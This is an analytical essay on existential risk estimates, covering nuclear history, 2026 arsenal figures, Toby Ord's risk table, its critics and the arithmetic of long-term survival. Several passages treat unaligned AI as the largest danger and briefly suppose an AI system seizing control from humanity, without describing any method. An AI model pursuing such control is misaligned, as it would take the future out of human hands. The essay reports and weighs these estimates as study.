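On 16 July 1945 the United States had enough material for about three bombs. It tested one that day and used the other two within a month. By 1950 it had around 300 warheads, while the Soviet Union, which first tested a bomb in 1949, had a handful. These weapons could destroy cities but not a civilisation spread over every continent. In 1945 and for some years after, the chance that a nuclear war would end humanity must have been close to zero.

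Nuclear weapons then quickly became more powerful and more numerous. The first full-scale thermonuclear device, which the United States exploded in 1952, released about 10 megatons. Ord notes that a single such bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. By 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The world total peaked in 1986 at roughly 70,000. If the danger depends on the ability to burn hundreds of cities at once, nuclear risk passed the natural level in the 1950s.

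The best argument for July 1945 as the starting date concerns the first nuclear test rather than war. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it could not. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), after the test.

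They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. Even when they assumed the fastest plausible reaction, the losses were greater at every temperature, so the burning would die out. The margin was less than a factor of two at the least favourable temperature, although other losses would have widened it. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

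Physicists now know that the first nuclear test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but a risk estimate depends on what people knew at the time, including the chance that they had made a mistake. A later test showed that such mistakes were a real possibility. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo test expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

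Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that the danger had been real enough to have such odds. At face value, three in a million equals three years of Ord's natural risk, incurred in a single morning. The chance of an undetected mistake in the calculation would have had to be 1 in 10,000 to match a century of natural risk.

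July 1945 was the first time people knowingly took a possible risk with everyone's future, and it began a process that led to large arsenals within fifteen years, but human-made risk did not settle above the natural level at that point. Moving that date to the 1950s has almost no effect on the wider argument, because Ord only needs the high risk to be recent, and ten years is trivial beside humanity's 2,000 centuries.

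### Arsenals and arms control in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, less than a fifth of the 1986 peak. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. Missiles and aircraft carried 4,012, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert. Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620.

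In his 2024 update, Ord gave three reasons for saying that "nuclear risk is up". He thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers much closer to war than anyone expected when he was writing the book, though not as close as in 1962. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, would soon expire, and he thought stockpiles would probably rise, perhaps by a lot. Finally, the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field.

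New START expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Russia had offered to keep the limits in place. The United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has refused to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller. In May, a third consecutive review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

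Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated the 1985 pledge that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and their statement did not mention a three-way reduction in arsenals, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reported.

Ord's forecast of rising stockpiles has come true only slightly so far. According to SIPRI, the total number of warheads fell by 54 during 2025 because Russia and the United States dismantled old ones, but the number available for use rose from 9,614 to 9,745. China's stockpile is growing fastest, but even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will be only about a quarter the size of the present American or Russian stockpile. These changes affect the chance of war more than its severity. A war in the next few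 years would involve roughly the same weapons as one in 2020, but there would be fewer treaties, inspections and lines of communication to help prevent it.

### By how much does nuclear risk exceed natural risk?

The answer depends on both probabilities. The table gives nuclear existential risk as a multiple of Ord's natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. The 5 percent row roughly matches the superforecasters' estimate, the 20 percent row the nuclear experts' estimate, and the 60 percent row a war rate of 1 percent a year.

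| Chance of a large nuclear war per century | If 1 in 1,000 such wars is existential | If 1 in 100 is | If 1 in 10 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.5 times | 5 times | 50 times |
| 20 percent | 2 times | 20 times | 200 times |
| 60 percent | 6 times | 60 times | 600 times |

Only one cell in the table is below the natural level, and it assumes both a superforecaster's optimism about war and 99.9 percent confidence that humanity would recover from one. In The Precipice, Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the natural risk and in the middle of the table. His estimate of 1 in 100 for the twentieth century is harder to reach through nuclear war alone. If the 1962 crisis had a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to war, and 1 in 100 such wars would be existential, it contributed a risk of between 1 in 1,000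 and 1 in 200. Later close calls could raise the total, particularly those of the 1980s, when the arsenals were largest, but reaching 1 in 100 still requires a less hopeful view of recovery.

The tournament forecasts support the same conclusion. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median forecast of about 0.004 percent for extinction by 2100 from natural causes other than disease. The superforecasters' median forecast for nuclear extinction was nearly twenty times as high, and the experts' was more than a hundred times as high.

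A supereruption and a nuclear winter would harm distant countries in much the same way, by dimming the sun and ruining harvests, so anyone who thinks civilisation would rarely recover from one should think much the same of the other. This weakens another sceptical argument, that natural risk might be as high as 1 in 1,000 per century, and so at least as high as Ord's nuclear figure, if supereruptions often cause a permanent collapse.

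The risks from supereruptions and nuclear war can be compared without knowing how often a collapse is permanent. At the highest published frequency, a supereruption has a 1 in 170 chance of happening in a given century. A large nuclear war has a chance of between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5, roughly eight to thirty-four times as high. If the Los Alamos team is right that little soot would reach the stratosphere, a nuclear war would be milder than a supereruption for most countries, though it would still destroy the cities of several industrial powers. For the two risks to be equal, a supereruption would have to be at least eight times as likely as a large nuclear war to end civilisation for good if it happened.

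## How do the estimates reach one in six this century?

Nuclear war makes up less than 1 percent of the risk that Ord sees in the next hundred years. Almost all of his 1 in 6 comes from technologies that were new, or did not yet exist, when he published *The Precipice* in 2020. The book gives his best guess for each danger over the century to 2120:

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 |
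|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
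| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| **All human-made risk** | **1 in 6** |

Unaligned artificial intelligence means AI that pursues goals that conflict with human values. The "other" row covers permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes carried back from other planets, aliens and the most radical scientific experiments. Ord counts ordinary pandemics as human-made because modern society has changed how easily diseases arise and spread.

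Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the natural risk. Engineered pandemics, AI, unforeseen dangers and the table's "other" row add up to nearly 19 percent, about 60 times as much. Adding all the risks overstates the total because it counts a century twice if two catastrophes would have happened in it. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18 percent, or 1 in 5.6, which is slightly more than 1 in 6.

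Ord's claim that humanity became its own greatest danger in the twentieth century rests on nuclear weapons and doesn't depend on forecasts about new technology. His claim that the risk is too high to last depends almost wholly on the four largest rows, because if nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage were the only human-made dangers, humanity would have a 97 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years. AI accounts for more than half of the total, which would be about 9 percent without it.

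### How Ord chose the numbers

Aird's (2020) database of published risk estimates includes two calculations that Ord gave to Wiblin and colleagues. For AI, Ord estimated a 50 percent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. He gave humanity an 80 percent chance of staying in charge of its future if that happens. Multiplying the 50 percent by the remaining 20 percent gives a risk of 1 in 10.

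The 50 percent reflects the general view among AI experts about when machines might outperform people at almost every task. The 80 percent is Ord's own judgement. He argued that odds better than 80 percent are hard to justify because the people trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful.

For nuclear war, Ord multiplied a 5 percent chance of a full-scale war in the next century by a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The 5 percent is surprisingly low, given that he thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis alone had at least a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war.

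No calculation of this kind is possible for unforeseen dangers, but there is a historical reason to include them. A careful list of threats drawn up in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI, so a list drawn up in 2020 is probably incomplete too. That makes it reasonable to give unforeseen dangers a probability above zero, but it hardly helps in choosing between 1 in 30 and 1 in 300.

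Ord's figures also assume that people will respond to the dangers. He wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compared humanity's situation to heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects humanity to remove one before pulling the trigger. That implies a risk of about 1 in 3 without extra effort, and someone who thinks 1 in 6 is too low may expect a weaker response than Ord does.

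The table gives each danger's direct contribution but not its effect on the others. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. He also guessed that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point by straining international relations and diverting effort. Older dangers therefore matter more than their direct contributions, mostly because they make the newer ones harder to manage.

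### How precise the numbers are

Ord warned that his numbers show only "the right order of magnitude" and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. These warnings amount to the same thing, because rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes a number by a factor of at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

Errors of that size change the total risk a lot when they are all in the same direction. If the four largest estimates are all three times too high, the total is about 6 percent, and if they are all three times too low, it is about 47 percent.

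In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird also doubted that even a factor of three was a wide enough margin of error. Astronomers have counted asteroids and have good models of impacts, but nobody has comparable evidence about dystopias or AI. Aird thought an honest estimate of those risks might be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

Aird also found it unclear what the AI figure covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual shift to a future run by machines and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI. If the 1 in 10 covers only a system seizing control, his full estimate for AI should be higher.

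### What changed between 2020 and 2024

Ord gave no new numbers in his 2024 update. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed by that much.

The clearest change was in the risk from climate change, which he thought had fallen for two reasons. Many of the direst predictions assumed very high emissions, a path the world is no longer following. Scientists also now know more about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The UN's climate panel had given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher figure. Its newer range is 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95 percent chance of a figure below 5°C. Most of the existential risk came from the extreme cases, so ruling some of them out lowers the risk even though the middle of the range has barely moved.

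Ord saw no clear direction in the risk from pandemics. Covid vaccines arrived within a year, whereas the previous record was ten years. Researchers had also made progress on sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and on cleaning indoor air, two defences that would work against unfamiliar germs. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and scientists kept making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He also expected AI to make biological weapons easier to build.

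Ord also found the picture for AI mixed. The leading systems in 2020 learned by playing games and had no information about human values, whereas language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. He thought the remaining problem was to make them care about it. He was also encouraged that language models are not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions), although he expected people to build agents out of them. Companies have since done so, which weakens that reassurance. He feared that a race among the world's largest companies would push laboratories into riskier releases, but he saw a real improvement in governments beginning to take the danger seriously.

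None of this changed his overall figure much. When The Generalist, an online publication, interviewed him in June 2025, its summary still gave his estimate as roughly one in six.

### What other people estimate

The estimate closest to Ord's total comes from an informal survey in 2008. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford to estimate the chance of human extinction before 2100, and the median answer was 19 percent. The participants gave 5 percent to superintelligent AI, 5 percent to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2 percent to an engineered pandemic and 1 percent to nuclear war. But twelve years later, Ord put nanotechnology in the "other" row with four more dangers.

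The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was much more thorough. Karger and colleagues recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who made forecasts alone, then in teams, and then again after reading other teams' arguments. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. For engineered pathogens, they were 1 percent among experts and 0.01 percent among superforecasters. The gap between the two groups narrowed little over months of argument.

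In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the tournament, scored the forecasts that could already be checked. Neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' very low estimate of the risk from AI, but a person can misjudge how fast a technology will progress and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

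AI researchers are more worried than the superforecasters. In a survey of 2,778 of them published in 2024, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. At the top of that range, just over half were at least as pessimistic about AI as Ord.

In his 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh assessed the evidence for each danger but did not estimate the total risk. He found the natural risk extremely low. He thought it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly cause extinction by themselves, but he regarded technologies not yet developed as plausibly the greatest direct danger. Ord's table ranks the dangers in the same order. The review offers much less support for the size of Ord's numbers, because ÓhÉigeartaigh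 describes researchers in this field as having to "fumble in the dark".

These estimates cover different periods and outcomes. The table converts them to a chance per century, assuming constant risk within each stated period. It also adds two estimates from the database. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over five centuries at 30 percent or more, and William MacAskill put existential risk in the twenty-first century at 1 percent.

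| Estimate | Method | Outcome | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Median of an informal survey | Extinction | 20 percent |
| Ord, 2020 | One person's judgement, danger by danger | Existential catastrophe | 17 percent |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Median after months of debate | Extinction | 8 percent |
| Leslie, 1996 | One person's judgement | Extinction | 7 percent |
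| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Median after months of debate | Extinction | 1.3 percent |
| MacAskill, 2019–2020 | One person's judgement | Existential catastrophe | 1.3 percent |

MacAskill and Ord are close colleagues with similar values and much the same information, and they still differ by a factor of thirteen.

### Objections to the estimates

Nobody can check these forecasts against results. A weather forecaster who says "10 percent" thousands of times can learn whether it rains a tenth of the time, but there is no such record for existential catastrophes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) examined 67 published figures covering 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best method. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments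 should not rely on such forecasts at all.

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, but he called this "kind of a random number" and said he would give different ones if asked again.

A number can also gain authority as people repeat it. The 2007 Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction as a modelling assumption. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* converted this to 9.5 percent per century and listed it beside the 2008 survey, though it expressed little confidence in either. Aird left the figure out of his database because the Stern team had not meant it as an estimate.

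Ord defends using rough numbers because people must make decisions about these dangers anyway, and a number exposes a judgement to criticism. He adds that someone who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100 is closer to his own estimate of 1 in 10 than it seems, because a modest amount of evidence would be enough to move a person from one figure to the other. Moving from odds of 1:99 to 1:9 would take evidence that is eleven times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. He also says that even a 1 in 1,000 risk would deserve serious attention. These arguments give good reason to take the danger seriously, but less support to the claim that the dangerous period must be short, because that claim requires a high estimate.

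The estimators are also a small group, and Aird warned that many of them had probably seen each other's figures. The 2008 conference took place at the University of Oxford, where Ord later wrote his book, so the agreement between its 19 percent and his 1 in 6 may partly reflect shared views. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, note that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires and millionaires pay for a disproportionate share of it. They doubt that the survey of machine-learning researchers behind Ord's AI figure can show whether AI is an existential risk. The survey supplied only the first half of his calculation, however, and the half Ord supplied himself is more contestable.

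Forecasts from outside this group are mixed. Superforecasters had no professional stake in the subject and gave much lower figures. AI researchers mostly work outside the field too, but many gave figures like Ord's.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the definition of existential catastrophe, because people disagree about what humanity's long-term potential is. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, but someone who values equality or freedom more than technological progress might not. The definition also leaves open how much potential must be lost and how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. They add that journalists regularly report the 1 in 6 as a chance of extinction.

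Ord answers that his definition of potential is broad enough that nobody has to choose among possible futures yet. That works for extinction, which closes off all of them, but less well for dystopias, because calling a society dystopian requires a view about what is good. Ord's table doesn't separate extinction from the other outcomes, so readers can't tell how far the 1 in 6 would fall under a narrower definition.

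Cremer and Kemp also criticise the practice of listing dangers and asking which could kill everyone. They argue that disasters can set off or worsen one another, and that a vague danger can rank above a familiar one because nobody can rule it out. Ord's allowance for great-power war partly answers the first point. The second is a fairly strong objection to the last two rows of his table.

Other critics think particular rows are too high. In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, David Thorstad argues that the case that climate change or engineered pandemics could cause extinction is much weaker than the numbers imply. Ord also thinks the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, and setting that row to zero would hardly change the total. The pandemic row contributes more to the total. A disease that killed everyone would have to be extremely lethal and still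 reach nearly every community on Earth, including remote ones that had been warned.

A 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at 0.00019 percent a year, or about 1 in 5,300 per century. That is some 175 times lower than Ord's figure. The estimate extends the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to much larger disasters. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that past data are unreliable in this range. Most past attackers had neither the means nor the wish to kill everyone, and past attacks can't show what future biotechnology will allow.

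One possible mechanism has become more concrete since Ord wrote. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They argued that such bacteria would probably evade both predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. This makes a figure well above 1 in 5,300 easier to defend, though still a long way from 1 in 30.

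James Fodor went further than Thorstad in a 2020 review of the book, putting the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05 percent and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 percent. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously, since he meant them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. The AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed some of Fodor's assumptions and gave substantially higher figures. Fodor had also considered only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

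The optimiser's curse is a more general reason to expect exaggeration. Suppose ten dangers each carry a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and each estimate has a one in three chance of being ten times too high. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is then 98 percent, and when that happens an overestimated danger tops the list. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026), a simulation with much larger errors overstated the top danger by a median factor of more than 50,000. With milder settings, the factor was still above 100.

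The simulation's result depends heavily on its assumptions. The blogger, who says he is not an expert, describes the 50,000 as highly uncertain. His model also treats each estimate as the truth multiplied by random noise, whereas careful estimators can allow for their own errors. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, and the effect is strongest for the risks with the weakest evidence, which are also the ones Ord rates highest.

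### Which estimates make the period short

If the risk is the same in every century, it must be at least 13 percent for humanity's chance of surviving five centuries to fall below one half, and at least 7 percent for ten centuries. Whether this century's risk would recur in later centuries is a separate question.

The 2008 survey and Ord's total pass the first test. The tournament experts' risk estimate passes only the second, since it implies about nine centuries. It would be higher if it also covered permanent collapse and dystopia, so it is not far from supporting "a few centuries." The superforecasters' and MacAskill's estimates each imply more than five thousand years, about as long as recorded history, and neither supports Ord's claim.

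The claim can hold even if the AI estimate alone is badly wrong. If the AI risk is 1 in 100 and Ord's other figures are right, the total is about 10 percent, and at that rate the chance of survival falls to one half after about seven centuries. If all four of his largest estimates are ten times too high, the total is about 2 percent and the period could last three thousand years.

Replacing Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with Fodor's, while keeping the rest of Ord's table, still gives a total risk of nearly 6 percent this century. At that rate, the cumulative risk would reach 50 percent in about twelve centuries. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the unforeseen and "other" dangers, for which Ord has the least evidence.

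## What makes a level of risk unsustainable?

Ord calls the present risk unsustainable because humanity could not survive many centuries at a risk of 1 in 6 per century. If the per-century risk *r* never changes, the chance of surviving *n* centuries in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Humanity would last an average of 1/*r* centuries, counting the one in which the catastrophe happens. The chance of survival falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*) centuries, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies these formulas to four of Ord's estimates: the total risk for this century, the total for the twentieth century, nuclear war alone over the next hundred years, and all natural hazards.

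| Risk per century | Mean number of centuries | Survival odds reach 50 percent | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 300,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6 | after 3.8 centuries | 16 percent | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | after 69 centuries | 90 percent | 1 in 12 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | after 693 centuries | 99 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | after 6,931 centuries | 99.9 percent | 74 percent |

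The mean survival time can be misleading, because a few unusually long survivals raise it. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the mean is six centuries, but the chance of surviving that long is 33 percent.

### Unsustainable over what span?

A level of risk can be low enough to last a thousand years but too high to last 300,000. Ord uses "unsustainable" with both kinds of span in mind. In *The Precipice* he means that the danger can't last more than a small number of centuries. In a later contribution to a United Nations report, reprinted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, he considers humanity's chance of surviving for about as long as it already has, which he puts at 300,000 years.

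For an even chance of lasting ten centuries, the risk must be below about 7 percent per century, but for an even chance of lasting 3,000 centuries it must be below about 1 in 4,300, which is roughly 300 times lower.

Ord's estimate of the risk in the twentieth century, 1 in 100, falls between these thresholds. At that risk per century, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting another 3,000 centuries, but its chance of survival would take 6,900 years to fall to one half, longer than all of written history.

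A risk that started at 1 in 100 per century could still make the period short if it kept rising. If it doubled every century, the chance of surviving six centuries would be just under one half. Human-made risk overtakes natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, but it has to be nearly 700 times as high to make surviving another thousand years unlikely.

The formula also requires a definite value of *r*, which nobody has. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 6 or 1 in 100 per century, and that it will stay constant. The average is about 9 percent, and using it in the formula would give humanity a 40 percent chance of lasting ten centuries and a 1 percent chance of lasting fifty. The correct method is to average the two chances of survival, which gives 53 percent for ten centuries and 30 percent for fifty. Over long spans, nearly all of the chance of survival comes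 from the possibility that the risk was low all along, so an uncertain estimate of 9 percent is weaker evidence of a short future than a firm one.

### Hellman's argument that nuclear deterrence must fail

People had applied the same arithmetic to nuclear weapons long before Ord wrote. The political scientist Joseph Nye recalls in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) that C. P. Snow, a British novelist with a scientific training, claimed in 1960 that mathematics made a nuclear war certain within ten years. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, made the argument more carefully in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985).

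Hellman described the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before nuclear weapons it could move between them, entering global war in 1914 and 1939 and leaving it in 1918 and 1945. He argued that the world could not return from a nuclear war, which would make it what mathematicians call an absorbing state. If the world has a fixed chance each year of entering an absorbing state, however small, it will eventually do so with probability 1.

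Hellman compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays with one bullet in six chambers has a 66.5 percent chance of dying within six pulls of the trigger and a 97.4 percent chance within twenty. In a later essay, *Nuclear War*, he explained that with 600 chambers the player can expect to last a hundred times as long, but anyone who never stops will eventually die. He thought that freezing or halving the arsenals would likewise only delay the war.

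Hellman's way out was a third state, which he called a world beyond war, in which people had given up war completely. This state is also permanent once reached, so global war is no longer certain. If the world has a chance *a* of global war each year and a chance *b* of moving beyond war, it will reach safety with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). Ord's Precipice can likewise end in either catastrophe or safety. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 in 6 per century, humanity is more likely to reach safety than destruction only if its chance of reaching safety is more than 1 in 6 per century.

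Hellman treated nuclear war as a point of no return because engineers plan for the worst case when lives are at stake. He did not claim to have shown that it would end civilisation. His rule is sensible for designing a bridge, but people would probably recover from a nuclear war, so "inevitable" is too strong as a forecast of humanity's end. If the survivors rebuilt their arsenals and ran the same risks again, recovery would only delay the end. With a 1 percent chance of war each year and a 1 percent chance that any such war is existential, the existential risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 percent per century.

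How soon to expect a nuclear war depends on the yearly risk. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter written more than thirty years after the first article, Hellman estimated that risk at around 1 percent. At that rate, a child born today who lives 85 years would have a 57 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war. In an exchange of letters with Dupuy, he pointed out that even a risk of 1 in 500 a year would add up to about 1 in 6 over 90 years.

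Hellman based the 1 percent on near misses, which engineers use to estimate the risk of accidents that have not happened yet. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had a perfect safety record until one crashed in July 2000. A tyre burst, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before that day Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. Anyone who had studied these failures could have seen that the clean record was partly luck. The method works less well for nuclear war, because nobody can measure how often a political crisis gets out of hand the way engineers can count burst tyres.

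Hellman knew the risk of nuclear war has not been constant. He thought the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of the total risk between 1955 and about 2021. He still used a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he judged that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a risk of about 1.2 percent a year, and was playing it once a year during the war, a risk of nearly 17 percent.

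### When a falling risk is enough

In the 1985 article, Hellman wrote that death in the roulette game was certain even if the probability "varies with time". This is true if the probability never drops below some fixed level above zero, but false if it falls towards zero quickly enough.

In *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989), Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues calculated that if people cut the yearly risk by a constant proportion, the chance that a war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. That chance rises to 1 if people make no cuts, or if the proportion they cut shrinks at a constant rate.

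Nye quotes an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance of nuclear war over all time is only 5 percent. Halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero, as some supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons object, but starting from 1 percent, it would keep the total for all time at about 2 percent.

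Garwin's rate of improvement is very fast, however. The yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 8,700 after twenty years and about 1 in 7 million after fifty. The world's stock of warheads fell by an average of only 4 percent a year between 1986 and 2026. If the yearly risk of war fell that slowly from 1 percent, the total risk over all time would be about 21 percent. But warhead numbers are a poor guide to the chance of war, and the number available for use has already stopped falling.

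Nye himself objects that years are not like separate coin tosses. He argues that the chance of war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962 and the crisis had frightened both governments. This is a good reason to doubt a constant rate, but it doesn't refute Hellman by itself, because a frightened government can also forget. If the chance of war is at least 0.1 percent every year, whatever happened before, then the chance of avoiding war for *n* years can't exceed 0.999^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. For Nye's point to show that deterrence can last, the lessons of each crisis would have to accumulate.

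Risk is unsustainable if its sum over successive centuries grows without limit. If *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, … are the chances of catastrophe in each century, given survival until then, the chance of surviving for ever is the infinite product (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)… Since 1 − *r* is never greater than e^(−*r*), the chance of surviving the first *n* centuries is at most exp(−(*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)). This bound goes to zero as the sum grows without limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

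If the sum of the risks over all future centuries is finite, the risks must eventually all fall below one half. For any risk *r* below one half, 1 − *r* is at least e^(−2*r*), so the chance of surviving all the centuries after that point is above zero. Humanity therefore has some chance of surviving for ever exactly when the sum of the risks is finite and no single century brings certain destruction.

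Risk can fall every century and still be unsustainable. The four paths in the next table all start at a risk of 1 in 6.

| Path of the risk | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 6 | 16 percent | zero |
| 1 in 6, then 1 in 7, 1 in 8, 1 in 9 and so on | 33 percent | zero |
| Falls by a tenth each century | 31 percent | 17 percent |
| Halves each century | 70 percent | 70 percent |

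On the second path, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 5/(*n* + 5), which falls towards zero even though the risk keeps declining. Over the first ten centuries, this path gives a slightly better chance of survival than one on which the risk falls by a tenth each century, so humanity could not tell from a thousand years of falling risk whether it was on a path that could last. If the risk started at 1 in 6, humanity would have to cut it by about a quarter every century to have an even chance of surviving for ever.

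### Existential security and the risk budget

Hellman's world beyond war has no risk of war. Ord thinks zero existential risk is impossible to reach and that trying for it might do harm. His goal is existential security, or lasting low risk, which is the first of three phases in his long-term strategy for humanity. Aird's *What is existential security* (2020) collects passages from The Precipice that contain Ord's arithmetic.

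If people brought the risk down to 1 percent per century and held it there, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, which Ord counts as about 5 percent of its history so far. If they instead kept cutting the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.5 percent. If the same cuts started from a risk of 1 in 6, the chance would be only 17 percent. Ord therefore wants the risk cut rapidly to a very low level, then reduced gradually.

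The Precipice compares keeping risk sustainable to living within a budget. Humanity can take only so much risk over its entire future, so the more one century takes, the less is left for the others. Someone who wanted an 80 percent chance of a full future and accepted a 1 in 6 risk this century would have 4 percent left for all later centuries combined.

In the United Nations text, Ord calls humanity's chance of survival "the ultimate nonrenewable resource" and says that nothing could restore any of it that is lost. He is right from the point of view of people now. If this century's risk is 1 in 6, no later achievement can raise their chance of a long future above 5 in 6. But if humanity reaches 2100, the people alive then will no longer face this century's risks, and they could draw up a new risk budget that leaves them out.

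Aird pointed out that Ord's requirement that risk keep falling for ever is stricter than necessary, because the future is probably finite. If some physical limit ends it after a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 percent.

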